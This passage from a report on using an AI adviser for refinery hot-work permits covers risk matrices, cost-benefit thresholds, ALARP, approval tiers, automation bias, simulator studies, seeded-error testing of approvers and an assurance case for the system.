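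Multiplying category numbers can also make the ranking of risks depend on which end of the scale is the worst. If 5 is the worst, a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 4 scores 8 and ranks below one that scores 3 × 3 = 9. If 1 is the worst, the same two risks score 4 × 2 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9, but the lower score is now the more serious, so the order reverses. A study of 30 oil and gas papers that promote matrices as best practice found both numbering systems in common use, according to a summary published by SPE.

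Practitioners have a reasonable defence of risk matrices, but it doesn't address Cox's criticism. Julian Talbot (2018) values matrices for producing timely workshop results and showing complex data concisely, while accepting that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In *What's wrong with risk matrices?* (2023), he argues that many critics blame the tool for a flawed method. That is fair to people who learn something from debating which colour a risk should be, but nobody misused the matrix in the example of A and B.

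*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and proposes replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. A refinery often lacks the data for that. It could use a matrix to sort the obvious cases and calculate the risk when the decision is expensive or the risk is close to a boundary between ratings. It should also calculate the risk when several small problems occur together, such as an overdue test, a faint smell and a welding job. Each might be rated low on its own, and ISO warns that users can't add up low risks in a matrix.

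### When acting is worth the cost

The calculation itself is short. Let p be the probability of the event, L the loss if it happens, e the share of that loss which the precaution avoids, and C the cost of the precaution. Acting saves p × e × L on average, so it is worthwhile when:

p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

For the weld, suppose that postponement costs £20,000 and avoids half the expected loss from a gas release, and that a release beside a welder costs £2 million on average. That average could mean that one such release in 20 ignites and that each fire costs £40 million. The threshold is:

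20,000 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 2%

A flagged permit has a 3.1% chance of a release, so postponing the job is worthwhile even though nearly all flags are false alarms. Postponing 32 such jobs costs £640,000 and prevents about one release, which would cost about £1 million. If each postponement cost £50,000 instead of £20,000, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of a release was above 5%, so the flag would justify only a cheaper response, such as a check.

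British law pushes the threshold down. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, a test that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes in full. No court has set a number. HSE has a rule of thumb that dates from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, under which costs of up to three times the benefit are not yet gross for risks to workers. The factor for the public runs from 2 for low risks to 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the threshold for the weld becomes:

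20,000 ÷ (3 × 0.5 × 2,000,000) = 0.67%

The pipeline operators' association UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). That would lower the threshold to 0.2%, the chance of a release for the refinery's average permit. No refinery could postpone every average job, so a result like this is a reason to look for cheaper precautions first.

If the portable monitor costs £200 and avoids 40% of the expected loss, its threshold is only 0.025%, so it is worth having on an average permit. It also weakens the case for postponement, which can now avoid only half of the remaining 60%. Postponement's e therefore falls to 0.3 and its threshold rises to 3.3%, just above the flagged permit's 3.1%. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the refinery should then add the monitor and go ahead with the weld. With the factor of 3, postponement's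 threshold is 1.1%, and the refinery should add the monitor and also postpone the weld. An AI system that presents the two precautions as a package hides the choice between adding the monitor alone and doing both.

Managers may also overstate C. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* treats the cost as net of whatever the company gains from the precaution, such as lower plant replacement costs. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* adds that deferred output doesn't count as lost. If the refinery can make up the day's production later, much of the £20,000 may not count.

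### Pricing lives and estimating rare disasters

Harm to people makes up most of L in a serious fire, so the formula needs a monetary value for each death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001. UKOPA updates this to about £2.5 million in 2025 prices and treats the new figure as a minimum.

A manager who rejects a safety precaution because of its cost implicitly puts a value on preventing a death, even if the company refuses to state one. For example, a manager who rejects a £20,000 precaution that would cut the chance of a death by 1 in 1,000 has valued preventing a death at less than £20 million. Another manager at the same company may reject one that works out at £1 million per death prevented. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends explicit values to make such decisions more consistent and transparent. Many people object that a life has no price, and that a company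 shouldn't weigh a welder's death against a day's production. The usual reply is that the figure is the value of a small reduction in risk to many people, not what anyone would accept in exchange for dying.

The reply leaves much of the objection unanswered, because the welder bears the risk while the company saves the money. The gross disproportion test partly corrects for this by favouring safety. HSE also says a company can't use the calculation to avoid good practice or a statutory duty, to justify an intolerable risk, or as its whole case. If good practice requires a working gas detector for hot work, the refinery has to provide one, whatever the result of the calculation.

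Another weakness is that nobody knows p for rare disasters. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year over a 25-year life, preventing it is worth £9,283 in 2003 prices. If that value is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, the figure is about £930,000. Explosions are too rare for the plant's own record to show which rate is correct.

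HSE accepts that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and doesn't find a result compelling if it exceeds the limit by less than that factor. For the weld, dividing 3.1% by three gives about 1%, which is below the plain threshold of 2% but above the 0.67% threshold that includes the factor of 3. The decision to postpone would therefore still hold if the score were three times too high, but only if the legal test applies.

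When the benefit is too uncertain to assess, UKOPA's guide uses the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify inaction. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, similarly argue that either high uncertainty or great potential consequences should make a company cautious. They apply this to AI because the industry has little incident data on it. The company also needs to identify the cautious option, such as postponing the weld, or leaving an alarm on when the advice is to bypass it.

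The formula is even weaker for security threats because intruders adapt, as *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out. If the refinery leaves a gate unguarded because p is below the threshold, and an intruder learns of this, p will rise.

### Approval tiers

The recommendation rating can determine who has to approve the advice. The scheme proposed here uses four factors:

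- severity, the worst credible harm if the advice is wrong
- reversibility, whether someone would notice the mistake and undo it before it caused harm
- novelty, how far the case differs from those on which the company has tested the system
- confidence, how strong the evidence is and what information is missing

Reversibility has to include detection and time, as Markussen and colleagues' analysis implies. For example, an operator can turn a bypassed gas alarm back on in seconds, but first has to find out that there is gas, and the bypass has removed the usual way of doing so.

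| Tier | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a portable monitor | The permit approver |
| 2 | Postpone a repair | The permit approver and whoever runs the affected unit |
| 3 | Bypass one gas alarm for a shift | An engineer independent of the job, with a substitute safeguard already in place |
| 4 | Test every gas detector less often | Site management, after a formal study |

The worst of the four factors should set the tier. Averaging them would let high model confidence offset a possible explosion. High confidence also shouldn't lower a tier, because it comes from the same system whose error the approval is meant to catch. Low confidence or an unfamiliar case can raise the tier. DNV's procedure for qualifying new technology is a precedent for this, since it sorts technology by its level of uncertainty, as Lootz and colleagues note.

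People should assign each type of action to a tier in advance, so that ordinary code can look up the tier. A language model shouldn't choose it, because such models rated risk badly in the SAFARI tests on car hazards. Unlisted actions can go to tier 3 until somebody classifies them. The company has to keep the upper tiers small, since senior engineers who receive 50 requests a day will not study them all.

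### Adding and removing precautions

A recommendation to add a precaution can usually go through a lower tier than a recommendation to remove one. An unnecessary monitor costs a little money, and the existing barriers stay in place. Removing a barrier makes the site depend more on those that remain, and if the removal was a mistake, staff may not notice until there is a leak.

Removals can be hard to recognise. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use continuous AI analysis of equipment as an argument for testing it less often. Such a proposal can look like an added precaution, because the monitoring is new. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016) gives a simple approximation for the effect of the test interval:

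average chance of failure on demand = rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval ÷ 2

If a gas detector develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, testing it every 90 days leaves a 1.2% chance that it won't work when needed. Testing it every 360 days leaves a 4.9% chance. A single late test adds much less risk. The chance that the refinery's detector has a hidden fault was 2.5% on the day its test was due and is 2.8% now, 12 days later. On these figures, the smell reports are the main reason for concern about the weld, and changing the test interval for every detector needs far more scrutiny than one overdue test.

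Added precautions can still do harm, for example when postponing a weld delays an urgent repair. UKOPA's guide cites Irish guidance that companies should weigh the risk a precaution removes against any risk it creates. Someone sent to find the source of a smell may walk into the vapour. After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint industry and regulator group, noted in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* that requiring operators to investigate leaks can put more people in the area when a cloud ignites. The lower tier should therefore cover only added precautions that the company has already checked for side effects, such as a certified portable monitor.

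### Whether the advice counts as a protection layer

A company that installs an AI adviser may want to count it as reducing risk in its major-accident calculations. Those calculations often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which the analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, then multiplies by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. If a pump seal fails once in ten years and two independent layers each fail 10% of the time, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year, or once in 1,000 years.

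The Leadership Group's rules require a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. Chambers, who helped assess the LOPA studies that British fuel depots produced after Buncefield, found that claims for operators' checks often covered only detecting the danger.

An AI recommendation can fail at any of the three steps. Suppose the model flags 80% of dangerous permits, people carry out the advice 90% of the time, and the action prevents half the releases it should:

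chance of success = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36%

The advice therefore fails 64% of the time, while analysts usually require a layer to fail no more than 10% of the time. Of the 20 releases that the refinery would otherwise have in a year, 12.8 would still happen, compared with at most two if the layer met the requirement. A better model alone can't meet it, because the advice would still fail 50% of the time even if every problem were detected and all the advice were followed. To meet the requirement, each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

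The 0.9 is optimistic for a busy approver. HSE notes that analysts typically assume a 10% chance that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. That is also about the best that a company can claim for an ordinary alarm with a human response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires any alarm credited with more than a tenfold risk reduction to meet BS EN 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems. That standard would be hard for a language model to meet because, according to Markussen and colleagues, AI in safety functions carries a considerable burden of proof.

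Advice can fail this test and still be useful. The Leadership Group considered software that warns operators about a stuck tank gauge or an unexpected movement of liquid. It called these systems useful aids, but didn't count them as layers because they usually relied on the same operator who had to stop the transfer. Analysts could count them only when estimating that operator's reliability. The same reasoning applies to an AI permit adviser. The refinery can use the adviser to prevent 7.2 releases a year while designing its barriers as if it didn't have one.

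### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the failure rates of layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated. But suppose a shared fault disables both layers 4% of the time (a common-cause failure), and separate faults bring each layer's total failure rate to 10%. Both layers will then fail together about 4.4% of the time, more than four times as often as multiplication suggests.

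The refinery has several possible common causes of failure. If a technician records a detector test that never took place, the AI system will process a false date, and an approver who checks the maintenance database will see the same false date. A dead detector silences the alarm and lowers the AI risk score. A portable monitor helps because it has its own sensor, but silicone vapour could disable both devices if both use catalytic beads, so an infrared monitor would be a better backup for a catalytic detector. Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override isn't an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

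When one person checks another's work, the Leadership Group tells analysts to ask why the checker would spot an error that the first person missed. If both rely on the same wrong information, the check has no benefit. The group distinguishes four levels of dependence between the two, from complete to low. An approver who reads the AI explanation and agrees with it is almost completely dependent on the AI. An approver who phones the technician for the detector's test reading before opening the recommendation is much less dependent. A second language model that reviews the first one's draft from the same documents may repeat its mistakes, so the company should measure how often both are wrong on the same cases before relying on the pair.

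A second check can also make the first person less careful, because they expect someone else to catch any error. Lootz and colleagues report that many experts and leaders in the Norwegian petroleum industry call their AI systems safe because a human will always be there to step in. If the approver meanwhile signs the permit because the system has already checked it, the refinery may have no effective check despite having two on paper.

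## How human approval works and when it fails

The refinery's approver now has a recommendation to postpone the weld, with an explanation and a rating. Their approval adds safety only if they can spot mistakes in the recommendation and are free to act on them. Both conditions are easy to write into a procedure, but either can fail during a busy shift.

### What the approver needs

The approver should know the unit and the job. For the weld, that means the person who signs hot-work permits, joined by whoever runs the unit if the weld is a repair. They need to understand gas testing and the AI system's weaknesses, for example that it can't account for a smell nobody reported. They can't assume that the software's developers understood fires. Elisabeth Lootz of Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, says in a 2025 interview, *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, that many developers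 from other industries have limited knowledge of barriers and risk management.

Reviewing the 515 flagged permits at 20 minutes each takes 172 hours a year. One person could easily manage that if the flags came evenly, but permit applications bunch at the start of a shift. If four flags came at 7:00, the last crew would wait until 8:20, and the approver will feel some pressure to read faster.

The approver also needs time to get information that didn't come from the AI system, by phoning the technician or walking to the pump.

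Authority means being able to accept or reject the advice without asking the person whose schedule it affects. A postponement costs £20,000 in this example, so a supervisor whose bonus depends on output has a reason to reject advice to postpone. The supervisor may also feel pressure to accept the advice, because agreeing with the computer is easier to defend afterwards than overruling it.

The company should record the recommendation exactly as it appeared on screen, along with the versions of the model and procedures behind it, the data and their timestamps, the decision, and the reason for it. Later it should add what people found on site. The record should also show whether the approver formed a view before or after reading the advice. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even if engineers worked out one themselves and merely accepted the other from an AI system.

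### Disagreement, silence and the right to stop

If the approver disagrees with the AI system, the approver's decision stands, and the approver records the reason in writing. Disagreements between people are harder to settle. If the approver wants to go ahead with the weld and the unit's operator doesn't, the weld should wait until a manager who isn't responsible for the day's production decides.

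Sometimes nobody responds to a recommendation. The company has to decide beforehand what happens then, depending on what the recommendation is. The times here are illustrative.

| Recommendation | If nobody responds |
|---|---|
| Postpone the weld | The weld waits, and a named deputy gets the request after 30 minutes |
| Bypass a gas alarm | The alarm stays on, and the request expires at the end of the shift |
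| Postpone an urgent repair | The control room phones the duty manager after 5 minutes, because waiting may be as dangerous as working |

A lack of response should never count as approval. When a plant has only a minute or two before something bursts, no approval procedure is fast enough, so the protection has to come from an automatic shutdown.

Workers must keep the right to stop a job, whatever the system recommends and whoever has approved the work. If a welder smells gas after the detector has passed its test and the approver has issued the permit, the welder should stop at once, without needing a score or a form to justify it. The software should not be able to lift the stop. A competent person can restart the job after a fresh gas test. Managers shouldn't count stops against a crew, or the crew will learn to keep welding when they smell gas.

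### Errors that get past the approver

Suppose 5% of the refinery's 515 recommendations a year, or about 26, contain a harmful error, meaning that someone could get hurt if people follow the advice. For example, the advice might be to postpone repairing a leaking flange or to use an uncertified gas monitor. Most false alarms are not harmful in this sense.

The number that get through depends on the share the approver catches:

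60% caught: 515 × 0.05 × 0.4 = about 10 get through

30% caught: 515 × 0.05 × 0.7 = about 18 get through

Both catch rates are assumptions. In the experiments on explanations, people overruled between about 38% and 97% of the AI's mistakes. The 60% rate is within that range, and the 30% rate is slightly below it, which seems reasonable for a tired approver with a queue. Better software can make up for a weak approver. If the refinery halved the software's error rate to 2.5%, the approver who catches 30% of errors would let through 9 instead of 18.

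Neither approver can act on the 4 dangerous jobs that the model never flagged, because they receive no recommendation about them. Someone will still have to sign an ordinary permit for each of those jobs, but an approver who is used to the flags may assume that an unflagged job is safe.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias has two forms, accepting wrong advice and overlooking what the system didn't flag. Siddique cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traced both to the way attention works rather than to mere carelessness. A person who has seen a system get 50 permits right has some reason to look elsewhere during the 51st, and when they have several other jobs to do, that is usually the sensible choice.

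Siddique also cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Models have improved a great deal since then and can do more, but users still have to work out which tasks are beyond them.

Havtil found that many companies rely on a constant human presence to monitor an AI system and intervene if it fails. Lootz objects that people have a limited ability to monitor automation without losing track of the situation, and that they become less able to step in over time. She adds that many digitalisation projects don't deal adequately with overtrust. The interview gives no count of companies, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. Nobody has better numbers because, at the time of the interview, the industry had no criteria for reporting AI incidents,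 and Havtil had received no reports of any and seen no systematic reporting inside companies. A company with no recorded failures of human oversight may therefore lack a way to record them.

Loss of skill, or deskilling, is a slower problem. An approver who stops working out hazards unaided may eventually be unable to, and a new approver who starts with the AI system may never learn. The evidence for this is thinner than for automation bias. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026) reports academic work involving Carnegie Mellon, Oxford, MIT and UCLA in which 10 to 15 minutes of AI assistance reduced people's persistence and weakened their independent problem-solving. That is worrying, but an effect seen just after brief use doesn't necessarily mean that people lose skills built over many years.

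A British project called ThinkSHARP may produce evidence from industry. HSE (2026) announced in March that the firm Emlyn Square was surveying engineers and safety professionals about AI in their work, with funding from the government's AI safety institute. The survey was anonymous and closed on 17 April, and respondents could volunteer for an interview. HSE lists the project in its 2026/27 programme as research on cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. No results appear to be public yet. The survey should show how often engineers use AI and for what, but it is less likely to show how many errors they miss, because they can't report errors they didn't notice.

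### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

The most relevant experiment put people in a simulated control room for a plant that made 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour and had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports that the wider study had 92 volunteers, with a mean age of 25, in four groups with different kinds of support.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* compares two of those groups, 48 people in all and mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Both groups had written procedures on a screen. The 25 people in one group also had a box of AI suggestions, and the 23 in the other didn't. Everyone faced the same three faults:

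- the automatic pressure control on a tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand
- the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to reduce the pump power while a slow backup started
- a temperature control failed, and the participant had to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague fixed the fault on site

The advice came from a probabilistic model built on the plant's physical equations. It forecast the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and picked the action with the best expected outcome. For the first fault, it recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, narrowed this to 5.6. As a sensible precaution, the software showed the exact figure only if it fell inside the first model's range.

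Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report the performance results from the same experiment. Together the two papers give this picture:

| Measure | Group with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Reaction, response and recovery times | Shorter |
| Accuracy of control settings | Higher |
| Consequences for the plant | Nearly the same |
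| Overall workload | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower |
| Awareness, by the participants' own rating afterwards | No significant difference |
| Awareness, by questions during the task | Lower |

Abbas and colleagues found that people with AI advice were faster and more accurate, but the plant ended up in much the same state as it did without the advice. They measured accuracy as closeness to the settings in the procedure manual. The AI advice was based on those procedures, so this partly measures whether people copied the advice.

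In the abstract of *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Abbas and colleagues say that the system can reduce workload, which is more than their data support. Participants rated six aspects of workload, and only frustration differed significantly (p = 0.02). If the advice had no effect and the six ratings were independent, there would still be an 11% chance of at least one result that strong. They also say in the abstract that awareness increased, but they report a drop in their results section. The evidence for that drop is much stronger than the evidence for reduced workload, with p-values that round to zero for the overall awareness score and two of its three parts.

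One plausible reason for the drop is that the AI system did the diagnosis. *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) describes the normal procedures as having steps for troubleshooting, control and evaluation, whereas the AI version skips the troubleshooting and gives the action. A participant could therefore stabilise the tank without working out what was wrong with it.

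This hardly matters when the advice is right, as it was in this experiment. Abbas and colleagues treated the control suggestions as ideal and counted departures from them as errors. They found that participants who departed further from the suggestions took longer to recover, but that shows only that following good advice helps. The experiment didn't test whether participants would catch bad advice, which is the most important question for approval. The participants also had an hour of training rather than years of experience on a plant.

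*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes several problems, some of which apply directly to a permit screen. Several participants didn't notice the AI suggestion at first. Many forgot to press the button that acknowledged it, so a log of clicks would not have reliably shown who had read it. One participant meant to close a window but pressed the emergency shutdown button, because both buttons were blue. Similar "accept" and "reject" buttons side by side on a permit screen could lead to the same mistake.

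Distrust was also a problem. Many participants preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, got confused and gave up on the AI. Abbas and colleagues add that people who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, but they illustrate this with only six participants. One of the six relied on the procedures alone, failed the task and then rated the AI highly for trust, perhaps out of regret.

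### The competence shadow

The simulator participants could check the advice against a working plant, which a reviewer of an AI-drafted hazard list can't do. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way such a draft narrows the reviewer's thinking, and his paper tries to quantify the effect.

He assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and that the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, four things reduce the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed. Each has an assumed value:

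- the draft sets the frame, so the engineer considers only 80% of the possible failures
- checking the draft takes up most of the effort, leaving 30% for finding omissions
- the engineer doubts findings that the AI didn't make, and keeps 70% of them
- managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time allowed to 60%

These effects multiply, so the engineer keeps 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of the usual ability. For a single reviewer, the model comes down to this:

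share of hazards found = a + (1 − a) × s × h

Here a is the share of hazards the AI finds, h is the share the engineer finds alone, and s is the fraction of that ability the engineer keeps when reviewing the AI's output. With Siddique's values, the result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68. Out of 100 hazards, the AI finds 65 and the reviewer adds 3, while the engineer alone would have found 85.

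Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Way of working | Calculation | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and one engineer reviews | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead engineer merges the lists | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 84% |
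| An engineer finishes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 | 90% |

When the engineers and the AI work separately, 0.3 × 0.4 allows for blind spots they share. When the AI only formats, there is a 3% chance that its work ends up including some real analysis, which would affect half the hazards. When the AI looks for gaps, one 0.7 reflects that the engineer's list somewhat constrains the AI's search, and the other is the share of its suggestions that the engineer accepts.

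Nobody has tested the model on people. Siddique says his values are illustrative and calls for controlled studies to measure them. Until then, the 68% means little, because the formula gives 65% if reviewers keep none of their ability and 95% if they keep all of it. Reviewing an AI draft could therefore be much worse or much better than working alone, depending on how much of their ability reviewers keep.

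The comparison also favours separate work because it sets three engineers against one reviewer. With three reviewers, the formula gives about 73% for the AI-first arrangement. With one engineer, it gives 84% for separate work. The 84% can't be right, because the engineer alone finds 85% and merging in a second list can't remove hazards from the first. The allowance for shared blind spots is apparently too large for the other values. Siddique also says that the AI would have to find at least 74% of hazards before a review of its draft matched the engineer alone, but his own formula puts that threshold at 84%.

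The model is still useful for working out what a company should measure. With a = 0.65 and h = 0.85, reviewing a draft beats working alone if:

s > (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (0.35 × 0.85) = 67%

The refinery could estimate s in an afternoon by having its approvers review old permits with known hazards. Half the approvers would get drafts that omit some of those hazards, and the other half would get no draft. The refinery would then compare how many of the omitted hazards each half finds. If the approvers with drafts find less than about two-thirds as many as the others, the refinery should stop showing the draft first.

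### Remedies and what they cost

Companies can choose among several remedies. The costs below are rough estimates for the refinery and assume that it has ten approvers.

| Remedy | Scheme | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | 5 extra minutes on each of 515 flagged permits | 43 hours |
| Seeded errors | 20 deliberately wrong recommendations, at an hour to write and 20 minutes to review each | 27 hours |
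| Second reviewer | 20 minutes on each flagged permit | 172 hours |
| Workload limit | No more than three reviews per hour | Little staff time, but some jobs start late |
| Practice without the system | Four half-days per approver | 160 hours |

The remedy with the most support is to have approvers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Siddique cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that design features that force people to think for themselves significantly reduced over-reliance on AI. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment that used this order for a simulated space-probe landing. Participants recorded whether they would go ahead, saw the computer's view, and then decided. The experiment varied how much background information people had, not the order, so it can't show whether the order helped. An approver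 in a hurry could also type "looks fine" just to get to the next screen. Requiring them to name the two most serious hazards would make that harder.

This is also the only remedy in the table that could easily extend to the four unflagged jobs. Spending five extra minutes on each of the 10,000 permits would take approvers 833 hours. If that prevented two of the four releases, it would take about 417 hours per release prevented, which would cost about £21,000 at £50 an hour. That is far more than the 11 hours per release for flagged permits, but small beside the £2 million that a release next to a welder costs in this example.

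Seeded errors are wrong recommendations that the company plants to see whether the approver catches them. Airports do something similar with software that adds fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays. Approvers should know that the company does this, but not when. The software must block the planted advice as soon as the approver accepts it, so that the test can't cause an accident. The main benefit is a measured catch rate, which the company can't get from real errors because it never learns about most of the ones approvers miss. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate. An approver who catches 12 has a rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%.

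A second reviewer catches more errors when working independently of the first. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, about 4 of the 26 get through. If the second person reads the same screen and catches 20% of what the first one missed, about 8 get through, which is little benefit for 172 hours of work. It would make more sense to keep second reviewers for the upper approval tiers and have them start from the site records, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

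The simulator results give some indirect support for workload limits. When alarms piled up in the third fault, the AI group's accuracy fell and its perceived workload rose. That fault was also harder than the others, so the alarms may not have been the whole cause. Amazu and colleagues report that the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none managed it. An instruction to ignore the queue probably won't work, so the limit has to be built into the software. Managers have to accept in advance that this will make some crews wait, or they will lift the limit on the first busy day.

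Practising without the system is the obvious way to counter deskilling, though common sense supports it more than trials do. Approvers can practise more safely on old permits than by turning the system off for a week, which would remove a protection, and the refinery already knows how the old jobs turned out. New approvers probably need more of this practice than experienced ones because they have no unaided skill to fall back on.

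The refinery would probably get the most benefit for the time spent by asking for the approver's own judgement first and adding a few seeded errors. Together these would take about 70 hours a year. The seeded errors would also show whether asking for the approver's judgement first was working.

### What an acceptance rate can show

Managers will probably look at the share of recommendations that approvers accept, since the software can count it automatically. A 99% acceptance rate could mean that the advice is excellent or that approvers accept it without reading it.

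Suppose one site's AI system makes harmful errors in 1% of its recommendations, and the approver catches all of them. Another site's system makes them in 20%, and the approver catches one error in 20. Both approvers accept everything else, so each accepts 99% of recommendations. At 515 recommendations a year, the first site carries out no harmful recommendations and the second carries out about 98.

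The acceptance rate is nearly as uninformative at the refinery itself. If approvers reject only the harmful errors they notice, one who catches 60% of those errors accepts 97.0% of recommendations, and one who catches 30% accepts 98.5%. In an average month of 43 recommendations, they would reject about 1.3 and 0.6 respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Records of how long an approver takes and whether they open the source data are more informative. If an approver accepts advice within ten seconds without opening the source data, the approval is probably careless, however good the advice. An independent engineer could also re-examine 50 accepted recommendations a year, and should expect to find about one harmful error if the approver catches 60% of such errors and nearly two if the approver catches 30%. That difference is too small to grade the approver reliably,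 so the review is more useful for finding out what kinds of error get through. Seeding errors deliberately is still the most direct way to measure how many the approver catches.

A target for rejections would make things worse. An approver who has to reject 5% of recommendations can meet it by turning down a few recommendations for portable monitors at the end of the month.

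## How the system is tested, secured and monitored

Even a careful approver misses some harmful errors, so the refinery also needs evidence about the AI system itself. It can organise that evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, from the UK's data protection regulator, describes the usual parts as goals, claims, context, arguments and evidence. The context sets out the assumptions and limits of each claim. A short case for the welding recommendation might look like this:

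| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If a gas detector near planned hot work is overdue for its test, the system will recommend postponing the job and adding a portable monitor, and following that advice is acceptably safe |
| Limits | This refinery, the current versions of the model and procedures, and planned work, not urgent repairs. The system only advises and doesn't count as a protection layer |
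| Argument | A database query finds the overdue test, and a fixed rule requires the monitor. Existing barriers stay in place, so wrong advice usually costs a day's work |
| Evidence | Replays of old permits, expert review, tests with missing data, a silent trial and the approvers' results on seeded errors |
| Strongest doubt | The maintenance database may list detector tests that nobody carried out |

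The doubt is serious because the refinery would use the same database to score the replays. If a technician signed off a test without doing it, the system would make no recommendation, and the replay would count that as correct. More replays can't fix this, but a real test puts gas on the sensor, so the plant's stored readings should show a spike at that time. If an engineer checks 50 recorded tests and finds a spike for each one, the share of false records is probably below 6%.

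The limits also affect how much evidence the refinery needs. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies AI in safety-related systems by usage level. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), level D means that the AI is not part of the safety function and existing risk reduction measures are sufficient. The welding adviser seems to fit level D, but it would no longer fit if the refinery began testing detectors less often because the AI was monitoring them.

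An assurance case can also go out of date. DNV's position paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* argues that one-time assessments can't manage the risks of AI. In its announcement of the paper, DNV (2026) recommends updating the evidence as models, data and operating conditions change, and assessing the whole system, including its users. DNV sells assurance, so it would benefit from this advice, but the argument is sound. An earlier DNV announcement, in Digital Refining's *DNV launches new recommended practices for safe application of industrial AI* (2023), warned that AI-enabled systems change within milliseconds, which could invalidate a certificate that normally lasts three to five years. That exaggerates the problem for a permit adviser, whose model usually stays fixed until someone updates it, although its documents and data change every day.

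Someone outside the project should review the case, because the people who built the system have an interest in its approval. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues offer outside reviewers a set of interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried these on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but neither tool could cause a physical accident such as a fire. The framework also isn't meant to establish that a good development process leads to good outcomes.

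### Failures and controls

DNV's 2024 report for the Norwegian regulator, by Markussen and colleagues, uses a bowtie diagram centred on an unsafe condition. The left side shows the threats that could cause the condition and the barriers that prevent it, and the right side shows the barriers that stop it from escalating into an accident. The threats include poor data, overfitting, hardware faults and sabotage. The table below applies this approach to the permit system.

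| Failure | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | The welder lacks a precaution | Approver's own list, review of finished jobs | Fixed rules for known hazards, right to stop work |
| Invented gas reading | Work starts without a gas test | Comparison with instrument records | Permit software takes readings only from an instrument or a named tester |
| Superseded procedure | The draft omits a current requirement | Automatic version check | Search excludes withdrawn documents |
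| Missing test record | The score is too low | Count of blank fields | Software treats a blank as an overdue test |
| Dead gas sensor | A leak looks like clean air | Test gas, portable monitor | Substitute monitor or postponement |
| Unreported smells | The score is too low | Site walks compared with the log | Reporting without blame |
| Drift | Too many or too few flags | Monthly charts, fixed test cases | Recalibration or withdrawal |
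| Automation bias | Approvers accept wrong advice | Seeded errors | Own judgement first |
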